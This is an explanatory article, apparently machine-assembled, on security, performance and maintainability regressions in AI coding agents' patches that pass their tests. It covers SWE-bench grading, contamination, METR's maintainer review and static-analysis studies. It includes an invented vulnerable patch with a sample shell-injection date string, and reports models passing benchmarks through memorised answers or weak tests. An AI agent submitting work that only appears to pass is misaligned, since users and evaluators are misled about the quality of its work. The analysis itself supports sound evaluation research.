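# Security, performance and maintainability problems in AI agents' code patches that pass their tests

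## What does a passing test suite show about a patch, and what does it leave unchecked?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and executing commands. It takes a description of a bug or a missing feature and produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code. Researchers and AI companies mostly grade agents by running the project's automated tests on the patched code. These tests are short programs that call the code with chosen inputs and check the results. Companies also train models by rewarding them for patches that pass the tests.

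A patch that passes its tests can still open a security hole, slow the program down or make the code harder to change. A test that only compares outputs will not show these problems. A hidden regression is a problem of this kind that a patch causes and the tests fail to reveal.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence on hidden regressions comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (changes that developers propose to a project) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and edited test files. They then ran each pull request's tests without and then with the rest of its changes, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The non-test part of each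 pull request is the task's reference patch, also called the "gold" patch.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests that will grade it. Once it has submitted a patch, the grading program does the following:

1. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs the project.
2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
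3. It applies the agent's patch.
4. It runs the test files that the pull request had edited.
5. It checks the results against two lists. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it, so they check the fix. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both times, so they check that existing behaviour has survived.

SWE-bench counts the issue as "resolved" only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks whether the fix itself works.

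Most later work uses a smaller set, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests. They rejected 68.3%, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest as the new set.

### A patch that passes and does damage

Suppose that a website lists everyone who has contributed to a software project since a given date. A user complains that some people appear twice, because they have sometimes typed their email address with capital letters. The old code ran the version-control program git directly, and it collected the addresses in a Python set, a structure that can find an item without searching through all the others. An agent rewrites the function like this:

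```python
def tidy(address):              # same body as clean_email() in accounts.py
    return address.strip().lower()

def contributors(since):        # since: a date typed into a web form
    log = os.popen("git log --format=%ae --since=" + since).read()
    people = []
    for line in log.splitlines():
        address = tidy(line)
        if address not in people:     # searches the list from its start
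            people.append(address)
    return people
```

The fail-to-pass test creates a small project with commits from `Ann@example.org` and `ann@example.org`, retrieves the contributors since 2026-11-03, and checks that only one address is returned. The pass-to-pass tests check that three different people still produce three addresses and that an empty project produces none. The patch passes all of these tests.

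The code is unsafe because `os.popen` passes its text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A visitor who enters `2026-11-03; rm -r uploads` in the date field gets the list and also deletes the uploads folder. This is command injection, number 78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types. No test fails because the tests only use the kind of dates users are supposed to enter.

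The list makes the loop slow on large inputs, which a small test cannot show. For *n* different addresses, the loop makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is three for the three addresses in the test and about five billion for 100,000. The old set would have needed roughly one lookup per address.

`tidy` does exactly what the existing helper `clean_email` does, so its output is right. But if somebody changes the rule in `clean_email` without knowing that a copy exists, months after every test passed, the site will have two different rules for deciding whether two email addresses are the same.

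A determined tester could catch the security problem with a malicious date and the performance problem by timing a run on a huge project. But SWE-bench takes its tests from the original pull request, where a developer normally adds tests to confirm one change. When Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, they warned that running tests was not enough, because they found that generated code was often "less comprehensive, efficient, or readable" than human solutions.

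### Wrong behaviour is a different problem

The invented patch gives the right answer for every date that a well-meaning user would enter. Many passing patches are functionally wrong even for ordinary input, and their tests check too little to catch the errors. Most criticism of "weak tests" in SWE-bench is about these patches.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from the algebra library SymPy. With a certain option switched off, the library failed to create a point in the plane and reported an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real numbers. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. SWE-bench also accepted a patch from an agent called CodeStory that skipped the check whenever the option was off, which allows points with imaginary coordinates to be created.

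Wang and colleagues measured how often passing patches are wrong, using patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's whole test suite, whereas SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request edited, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each agent's patch from the reference patch, and found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the patches. Because a difference is not always a mistake, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. By extrapolation, about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect.

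*SWE-ABS* (2026) later reported a higher figure. Its method adds tests for code that a patch affects, then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes further tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. That figure depends on the new tests being fair, though. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of such methods, the researchers found new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them before the main evaluation.

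Stronger functional tests would do little to expose the problem with the contributors page, because its output matches that of a good human fix, and additional tests with sensible dates would only confirm the match. Detecting hidden regressions requires other methods, and a study that finds functionally wrong patches measures a different problem. The two problems can occur together, and both may contribute to the finding in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject many passing patches.

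Well before language models, researchers on automated program repair called a patch "plausible" if it passed the available tests and "correct" only if it removed the defect. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined three programs that generated candidate patches and kept those that passed. One of them, GenProg, had been reported to repair 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. Some of the acceptance tests had checked only that the program exited without an error code, regardless of its output. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Some of the plausible patches also introduced integer and buffer overflow vulnerabilities.

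The current definition of correctness covers only what a patch's code computes. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) defines a correct patch as a plausible one (one that passes the tests) that is also semantically equivalent to the developer's patch. A patch can meet this definition even if it takes a thousand times as long to run as the developer's or duplicates half of another file.

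### Security, performance efficiency and maintainability

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, published as *Systems and software engineering* (2023), provides terms for the rest. It divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. One is functional suitability, which includes functional correctness, meaning that the product gives accurate results when its *intended* users use it. The visitor who deletes the uploads folder through the shell command is not an intended user, so the function can be correct by the standard's definition and still be dangerous.

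Performance efficiency is a product's ability to work within specified limits of time and throughput, and to use resources such as processor time, memory and storage efficiently, under specified conditions. The conditions matter because the list in the example is harmless under those of the test. Security is the product's ability to protect information from people who have no right to it and to withstand attack. Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently its maintainers can change it. Engineers commonly call these non-functional properties.

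Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, reviewed 109 papers on the non-functional quality of generated code and found that research concentrated on security (33.6% of the work), performance efficiency (23.3%) and maintainability (17.2%). Practitioners in their two industry workshops instead put maintainability and readability first, and worried that generated code would add technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later.

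### Worse than what?

Studies can measure a regression against the code before the patch or against the reference patch. On the contributors page, both comparisons give the same result, because the old code ran git safely and used a set, and a sensible human fix would have kept both and added a call to `clean_email`.

Comparing an agent's patch with the old code can easily give a different result from comparing it with the human developer's reference patch. Suppose the old code already built its shell command unsafely from the date, and the developer fixed this along with the reported bug. An agent that leaves the line alone has added no vulnerability, so a comparison with the old code shows no regression. A comparison with the reference patch shows a weakness that the developer removed and the agent did not.

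For speed, the disagreement is often reversed. If the old function crashed halfway through a large file, any version that reads the whole file will take longer, so every correct fix looks like a slowdown compared with the old code. Compared with the reference patch, only an unusually slow fix does. A fix that adds a single `if` also raises cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function) by one, but the human fix may have needed the same `if`.

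The old code is therefore the better baseline for judging whether a patch did harm, and the reference patch is the better one for judging whether the harm was avoidable. Neither is a standard of good code, and the reference patch can contain vulnerabilities even though maintainers merged it. Human developers also tend to do more than the issue asks, and Jimenez and colleagues noticed that many reference patches made structural improvements well beyond the reported problem. Patches from Claude 2, the best model they tested in 2023, averaged 19.6 lines, compared with 44.1 for the corresponding reference patches. An agent's patch that fixes only the bug can look worse than such a reference patch without having damaged anything. It can also look cleaner simply because it is shorter and has fewer places for mistakes.

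### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also fail a good patch. OpenAI's screening in 2024 found a task from the library scikit-learn based on an issue about code that ignored an option called `copy`. To pass, a patch had to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. The screeners flagged 61.1% of the tasks they reviewed for tests that might reject valid solutions.

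SWE-bench Verified was supposed to leave such tasks out. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test for the code checker pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not specified in the issue. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the audit covered tasks that models tended to fail, but the defective tasks it found amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or one in six.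 Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had put the share of defective tasks at 5 to 10%.

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one issue from the web framework Django and produced the exact reference patch. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of other fixes word for word. Scores kept rising, and by April 2026 the top result was 93.9%, according to Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, in a discussion reproduced on Brian Lovin's site. A model with that score must have passed around fifty of the 82 tasks that the auditors considered extremely difficult or impossible, which is hard to explain without some memory of the answers.

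Both faults affect studies of hidden regressions as well as leaderboard scores. A model that remembers the human fix may write code of similar quality, which would look safer and tidier than its work on an unfamiliar project. Overly strict tests reject sound patches that differ from the reference patch, so the passing patches that researchers examine may resemble human work more than agents' patches usually do. The tasks are also small and similar. Brand and Denain report that 87% are bug fixes, nearly half come from Django, and the reference patches for tasks rated at under 15 minutes change five lines on average. Such short patches leave little room for a vulnerability or a badly designed class, so results from these tasks may understate the problems agents introduce when they write whole features.

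OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public tasks led it to estimate that about 30% were broken. Some tests were again too strict. Others checked too little of the requested feature, which human reviewers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

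## Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes enter its code, and they judge a patch by more than its test results. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed agents' patches from SWE-bench Verified as if they were ordinary pull requests. The maintainers rejected most of the patches that had passed the tests. Some of those patches were badly written and others did not work, so the rejections need to be separated by reason before they provide much evidence about hidden regressions.

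### The review

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models that the research group Epoch AI had already run on the benchmark: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project in its historical state. The maintainers then accepted the patch on GitHub or requested changes, giving a main reason for each request. They also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

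The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from agents and 47 reference patches. They knew that some patches came from humans, but not which ones.

The appendix lists 265 of the 296 patches as having passed the tests (30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 for the five models). Maintainers also reviewed the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. METR tested whether maintainers grew harsher or milder as they saw the same issue repeatedly, and found no effect of order. That analysis covers 329 passing patches, which does not match the appendix's other counts, since the 265 passing patches and the 47 reference patches total only 312.

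### What a 68% acceptance rate for human patches means

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the reference patches, although all of them were already part of the project. A single rejection in this study is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR treated 68% as the expected score for good work and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the reference patches pass the tests.

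When failing patches are counted as rejected, the models' test scores average 34.9 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points higher than their adjusted rates (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human reference patches. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject "roughly half" of the passing patches even after the adjustment, though the averages give about 42%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, but that range doesn't include the adjustment for the third of reference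 patches they also rejected.

Most of the rejected human patches seem to have been nearly mergeable. The maintainers rated the average reference patch as 90% of the way to mergeable, and about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way. Another maintainer, or the same one on another day, might have accepted the rejected patches despite the objections. Some of the objections may have been sound, though, because a project's standards can rise after it merges a patch.

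Dividing by 68% assumes that good patches from agents draw such objections as often as good patches from humans. If the maintainers recognised code that was already in their project and judged it more leniently, 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. There is still a gap across that whole range, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 24.2 points.

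When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated its progress above 80%, the raw gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore came from patches that the maintainers sent back but considered nearly finished.

### Bad code or wrong code?

The maintainers could choose from three reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not fix the issue or had bugs ("core functionality"), it damaged unrelated code ("breaks other code"), or it was verbose, ignored the project's standards or had similar faults ("code quality").

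METR charted how the shares changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of accepted patches rose sharply, but so did the number that passed the tests and still failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had few additional patches accepted, but patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

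The same differences appear in the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR calculated it once using test results to determine success and once using the maintainers' judgments.

| Model | Passing patches, from 95 tasks | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
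| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but when maintainers judged its patches, it did no better than a model from the year before. The exact minutes are unreliable. SWE-bench sorts its tasks into a few broad bands of difficulty, so METR had to extrapolate to task lengths for which the benchmark has hardly any tasks.

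The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional failures. In the Hacker News thread *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged*, which mustaphah (2026) opened, a commenter called kqr read the chart as showing that "a quarter or so" of the passing patches did not solve the problem.

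If that reading is right, the maintainers reject about 61 of every 100 agent patches that pass, including about 25 that do not fix the issue. They accept 39 of the remaining 75, or 52%, compared with 68% of the reference patches. Plain errors would then account for about 14 of the 34.9 points in the raw gap, and everything else for about 20. But much of that 20 is the ordinary pickiness that human patches also faced. The weakness specific to working agent patches is the difference between 52% and 68%, which includes a few cases of broken code elsewhere in the project. This breakdown rests on one person's reading of a chart, so it can only show rough proportions.

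A quarter is more than the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated or the 20% that the *SWE-ABS* tests rejected. The gap may arise partly because the sets of agents differ and because maintainers know requirements that nobody wrote down. Wang and colleagues also left many suspicious patches unclassified because the issue was too vague to determine the right behaviour, whereas a maintainer has to accept or reject such patches.

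Several readers thought the maintainers had been fussy. One commenter in the thread that mustaphah opened lost some confidence in the findings after seeing a patch sent back over a code comment. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that good and bad style come down to the maintainer's opinion. He also pointed out that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. The reference patches partly address the complaint about fussiness, because they had to satisfy the same four people. But they had an advantage, because their authors had usually discussed the code with the project's reviewers and could adapt it to the house style before the merge.

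"Code quality" in this study also covers only some of a patch's non-functional properties. METR's form had no category for security or performance problems, and nobody asked the maintainers to look for them. A maintainer who spotted one would have had to file it under something else.

### Is the gap growing?

METR fitted straight lines to the five models' scores and found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20 and includes zero. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five that wasn't the leading model on the benchmark at its release, the difference drops to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened for Sphinx and pytest but not for scikit-learn. METR reasonably calls this weak evidence that the gap is growing.

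Even if the gap is widening, passing patches may not be getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 40% of them. If a model passes the tests on 30% of the tasks, maintainers accept its patches on 12%, a gap of 18 points. If a later model passes on 66%, they accept its patches on about 26%, and the gap grows to 40 points even though the passing patches are no worse. The unadjusted trend of 15.5 points a year looks more solid, with a standard error of 4.6, but it is especially open to this explanation.

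Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, however, concludes from the same data that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The blogger compared three descriptions of the acceptance rates alone: a rising line, a single step up near the end of 2024, and a flat line. To test each description, the blogger left out one language model at a time, predicted its rate from the others and measured the squared error. The flat line had the lowest error at 0.0100, followed by the step at 0.0117 and the rising line at 0.0129.

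Five data points can't support that conclusion. Taking the square roots of these scores gives a typical error of about 10 percentage points for the flat line and 11 for the rising one, which is a very small difference. With so few points, leaving out the first or last can greatly change the slope of a line, so the method tends to favour a flat one. The flat line also leaves out the step up after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the blogger can see in the plot and METR describes as a large increase. GPT-5's poor code quality also lowers the later part of the series. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread objected to fitting straight lines to percentages at all, but over such a narrow range an S-shaped curve gives practically the same result.

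Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, was more optimistic. According to The Decoder, he argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. That would take ten to twenty months if maintainers' verdicts improved at the same pace, but this sample is too small to show whether they do.

### Conditions that helped or hurt the agents

Each agent had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise a patch after review. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only one more round. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that agents can't write mergeable code. It thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. But it warns against assuming that an agent with a benchmark score of 60% can resolve 60% of real issues on its own.

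The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the service that runs tests and style checks on every proposed change, because METR could not keep it working on old versions of the projects. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, but they had to find style errors by eye, which the checks would normally have reported to the contributor early on. The agents were judged more leniently than a human would be in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which nobody had instructed the agents to write.

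METR's assumption that no maintainer would merge a failing patch is more doubtful. In the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, METR found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work, and correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%, and the 31 patches were not a random sample. OpenAI's audit found tests that accept only one particular implementation, which is a reason to suspect a higher rate. If the true rate were 20%, the maintainers would have accepted patches on about eight more tasks in every hundred, and the raw gap would shrink from 35 points to about 27. The share of *passing* patches that the maintainers rejected would stay the same.

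The gap also varies by project. In METR's appendix, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest's gap is larger because its code is harder to write well or because its reviewer was stricter.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Entropic Thoughts noted that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any later model. FrontierCode, a benchmark built to score mergeability, grades newer models differently. The other evidence is informal. In the Hacker News thread, a developer who builds such evaluations, and has a commercial interest in them, reported running three newer OpenAI models on three open-source projects. The models had similar test scores but differed greatly in code quality and in how closely their patches matched the original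 ones. GPT-5 and the Claude models show the same pattern in METR's table.

### Larger patches in an earlier study

Seven months earlier, METR had run a smaller version of the experiment on much larger changes (*Research Update*, 2025). The reference patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the Python testing library Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points).

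METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and found none that could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other quality problems such as verbose or brittle code. One was functionally wrong despite passing.

In one of the four passing patches, the agent added a function that cuts up a string without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store in several pieces. METR judged the patch functionally identical to the human one. But it was longer, it checked its inputs in ways the function did not need, and it counted the characters with new code although the library already had a function for that, `numGraphemeClusters`. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person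 would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average for the four patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had spent per issue.

The earlier study's result of none out of four is consistent with the 39% that maintainers accepted in March. If the true acceptance rate were 39%, all four patches would be rejected about one time in seven. The earlier study also had stricter criteria, because missing tests and documentation counted against a patch, and both projects are mature and have high standards. On the other hand, the reviewers were METR staff who knew that an agent had written the code and had no human patches to calibrate against.

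Only the earlier study can compare failing patches with passing ones, because its reviewers inspected both in full. Of the 11 patches that failed the tests, 73% had formatting or typing errors and 64% had other quality problems, compared with 75% and 50% of the four that passed. METR found no sign that passing the tests was associated with better code, but with so few patches it could easily have missed a real difference.

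## What do measurements of all three properties on the same passing patches show?

Xin Sun and three colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden measured security, maintainability and performance on the same patches, all of which had passed their tests. They used automatic tools, whereas METR relied on maintainers' judgment.

Sun and colleagues measured all three properties on the same passing patches in two experiments. The first, in the paper whose literature review and industry workshops appeared earlier, covered 17 issues that three models all solved. They reported that the agents' patches drew more than ten times as many maintainability findings as the human ones. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, July 2026) describes the larger second experiment, which examined up to 133 passing patches from each of four models and found that most of them left the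 measurements unchanged. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all the extra findings in the 17-issue experiment came from one issue about a stray space.

Both experiments use SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 SWE-bench tasks from 11 Python projects. Django supplies 127 of the tasks and SymPy 80.

### How the tools measure a patch

CodeQL is a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and reports suspicious patterns. Each report is called a finding, and some findings are false alarms. Sun and colleagues scanned the whole repository before and after each patch, then subtracted the first number of findings from the second. If the old code has 200 findings and the patched code has 201, the net change is +1 and the patch counts as a regression. A negative change counts as an improvement, and zero counts as neutral.

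The subtraction depends on recognising the same finding in both scans, which is difficult when code moves. If a patch moves a function further down its file, the comparison can list an unchanged warning as one finding removed and another added. These cancel out in the net count, but the warning still appears in a list of "new" findings. In the July 2026 study, the same rules often appeared among both the added and the removed findings, including `cyclic-import`, which reports modules that import each other. Sun and colleagues therefore treat such changes as changes in CodeQL's report, not necessarily in the quality of the code.

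For maintainability, the July 2026 study also used Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 in CodeScene's commercial analysis tool. *Code Health*, CodeScene's own description, lists more than 25 factors, including long functions, deeply nested conditions and duplicated logic. According to *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), which compared maintainability metrics with human assessments, a file is healthy at 9 or above and in the alert range below 4. Length alone lowers a file's score, so a fix that adds three sensible lines to an already long file can count as harming maintainability.

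Sun and colleagues gave each patch the score change of its worst-affected file. Under this rule, a patch that improves two files and slightly worsens a third counts as a regression, so regressions are easier to find than improvements.

Some evidence suggests that the Code Health score reflects real difficulty. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites work in which low scores predicted a higher risk that AI tools would introduce defects. But much of that research comes from CodeScene itself, and the comparison with human assessments found disagreements as well as agreement.

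Sun and colleagues measured performance by recording how long the benchmark's tests took and how much memory they used. In the July 2026 study, they ran the tests five times per patch and averaged the processor (CPU) time and peak memory. Small test inputs can hide a slow loop, as on the contributors page.

### Four hundred findings and one deleted space

In the 17-issue experiment, GPT-4o passed the tests on 16% of the 300 tasks, DeepSeek-Reasoner on 20% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 36%. Sun and colleagues compared the patches for the 17 tasks that all three solved.

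| | Reference patches | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per patch | 2.65 | 16.71 | 2.35 | 5.94 |
| Maintainability findings | 30 | 425 | 422 | 416 |
| Security findings | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean test runtime | 14.3 s | 23.3 s | 17.7 s | 16.7 s |
| Mean memory | 23.5 MB | 44.5 MB | 25.0 MB | 27.3 MB |

The maintainability row is weaker evidence of hidden regressions than it looks, because most of the findings come from one task, xarray-5131. That task accounts for 386 of the findings in GPT-4o's patches, 392 in DeepSeek's and 386 in Claude's. The other 16 issues account for about 39 findings in GPT-4o's patches and about 30 in each of the other models' patches. All the reference patches together had 30.

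Xarray is a library for labelled tables of numbers. The user who opened this issue reported that when Python displayed a grouped dataset, the first line of the output ended in an unwanted space. Jimenez and colleagues reproduced the task when they introduced SWE-bench, along with a correct patch from one of their own models. The patch is identical to the human fix and only deletes the space from a text string.

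Deleting a space can't create hundreds of maintainability problems, so the comparison is probably faulty. Most of the findings are cyclic imports, of which GPT-4o's patches supposedly introduced 360, DeepSeek's 365 and Claude's 360. If the scan before the patch covered fewer files than the scan after it, for example, CodeQL would report xarray's existing cycles as new. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that the models add or reorganise imports without regard to how the project's modules depend on one another. That might explain a few cycles, but it is hard to see how three models could each add about 360 while fixing a stray space.

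The remaining findings are also weak evidence about the patches. CodeQL's rule against unused global variables produced 35 or 36 findings for each model and all 30 findings for the reference patches, or roughly two per issue whoever wrote the fix. At least seven of GPT-4o's patches, each for a different Django issue, had exactly two maintainability findings. Unrelated fixes would rarely match this closely unless something in the projects or the procedure produced the same warnings each time.

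Across 17 issues, the models' patches drew two to four more security findings than the reference patches. All the new findings came from one rule about storing sensitive data unencrypted. Sun and colleagues report that later versions of the xarray patch "improved" on security too, so at least some of these findings also come from the stray space.

The difference in patch size is easier to believe. GPT-4o added more than six times as many lines as the human developers, while DeepSeek added slightly fewer than they did. Even this is an average over 17 patches, so one or two very long ones could raise it considerably.

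### Runtimes that fell whatever the prompt

GPT-4o's patches appear to make the tests run 63% longer than the reference patches do. Sun and colleagues then asked the models to rewrite their patches with one property in mind, using a separate prompt each for maintainability, security, runtime and memory. They measured all the properties again, whichever one the prompt had named. These are some of GPT-4o's runtimes in seconds, with a dash where the new patch no longer passed:

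| Issue | Original patch | Maintainability prompt | Security prompt | Runtime prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11039 | 38.8 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| django-11099 | 23.4 | – | – | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| django-12983 | 28.3 | – | 12.1 | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| django-13658 | 68.8 | 46.4 | – | 49.6 | – |

The runtime prompt seems to make patches faster, but the other prompts do so about as well. All ten patches that still passed their tests after the runtime prompt became faster. On django-12983, the patch was faster after the security prompt than after the runtime prompt.

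The computer was probably slower when it ran the original patches, which would explain the first row. Sun and colleagues used one workstation with 16 GB of memory, and they acknowledge that they did not record background activity, which may have affected the timings. GPT-4o might instead have written better code on any second attempt, but then its original fix for one Django bug would have had to add about 25 seconds to the test run, and every rewrite would have had to remove most of that delay by accident. If the computer was slower, GPT-4o's 63% disadvantage may also be mostly noise.

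The memory results have a similar problem. Under the runtime prompt, all ten passing GPT-4o patches used between 168 and 223 MB, while most of the original patches had used less than 80 MB. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the model used more memory to make the code faster, as programmers do when they store results to avoid recalculating them. But ten unrelated bug fixes are unlikely to all fall in the same narrow range. In the July 2026 study, which measured memory more carefully, the median for ordinary reference patches was 216 MiB (about 226 MB). About 200 MB therefore seems normal for these test suites, and memory use for the original patches was probably measured differently.

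The other models' results suggest the same thing. When the prompt asked for security, DeepSeek's patches used less memory in every issue it still solved, while the memory prompt had no consistent effect. Claude's patches used less memory in every issue under the security, runtime and memory prompts. These results are statistically significant, but that only shows that the measurements differ consistently, not whether the patches or the measuring conditions caused the difference.

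### Asking for one property at a time

The prompts for rewriting combined the original task with CodeQL's report on the model's patch. Many rewritten patches stopped passing the tests. Of the 17 issues that each model had solved, it still solved this many:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Security | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Runtime | 10 | 15 | 16 |
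| Memory | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Some of the passes would have been lost even if the prompts had not mentioned quality. Sun and colleagues chose these issues because all three models had passed them, and a model that passes once does not always pass again. This is especially true of GPT-4o, which solved only 16% of the benchmark. A second run with the original prompt would show how many passes disappear by chance, but Sun and colleagues compared the rewrites only with the first patches.

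Formatting errors explain more of it. Under the memory prompt, seven of GPT-4o's nine failures and all three of Claude's were malformed, meaning that the grading program could not apply the changes as written. These patches may still have contained a sound idea.

Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4o's result under the security prompt. It still solved two issues, compared with ten under the runtime prompt, and only four of its 15 failures were malformed patches. DeepSeek also lost more solved issues under the security prompt than under any other. A plausible reason is that these bugs were unrelated to security, so a model trying to make the code more secure was likely to change parts that already worked.

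The maintainability and security prompts did not reliably improve the properties they targeted. Under the maintainability prompt, GPT-4o reduced the number of findings in five of its nine surviving patches and left the other four unchanged. DeepSeek's count fell only for xarray-5131, where the original count was meaningless, and rose for a few other issues. Claude's count rose for two Django issues. No model improved significantly on either property, and some rewrites had more security findings than the originals.

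GPT-4o's patches for django-11039 show how loosely the results were related to what each prompt targeted. Its original patch had ten maintainability findings. The maintainability prompt left all ten in place, the runtime prompt raised the number to 14, and the memory prompt cut it to two.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can't be trusted to improve one property on request without a check afterwards. Their results support this for maintainability and security, at least for these models and a single prompt. The apparent gains in speed and memory don't show that the prompts worked. The apparent trade-offs between properties rest on the same measurements, so they are no better supported.

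### Do newer models write cleaner patches?

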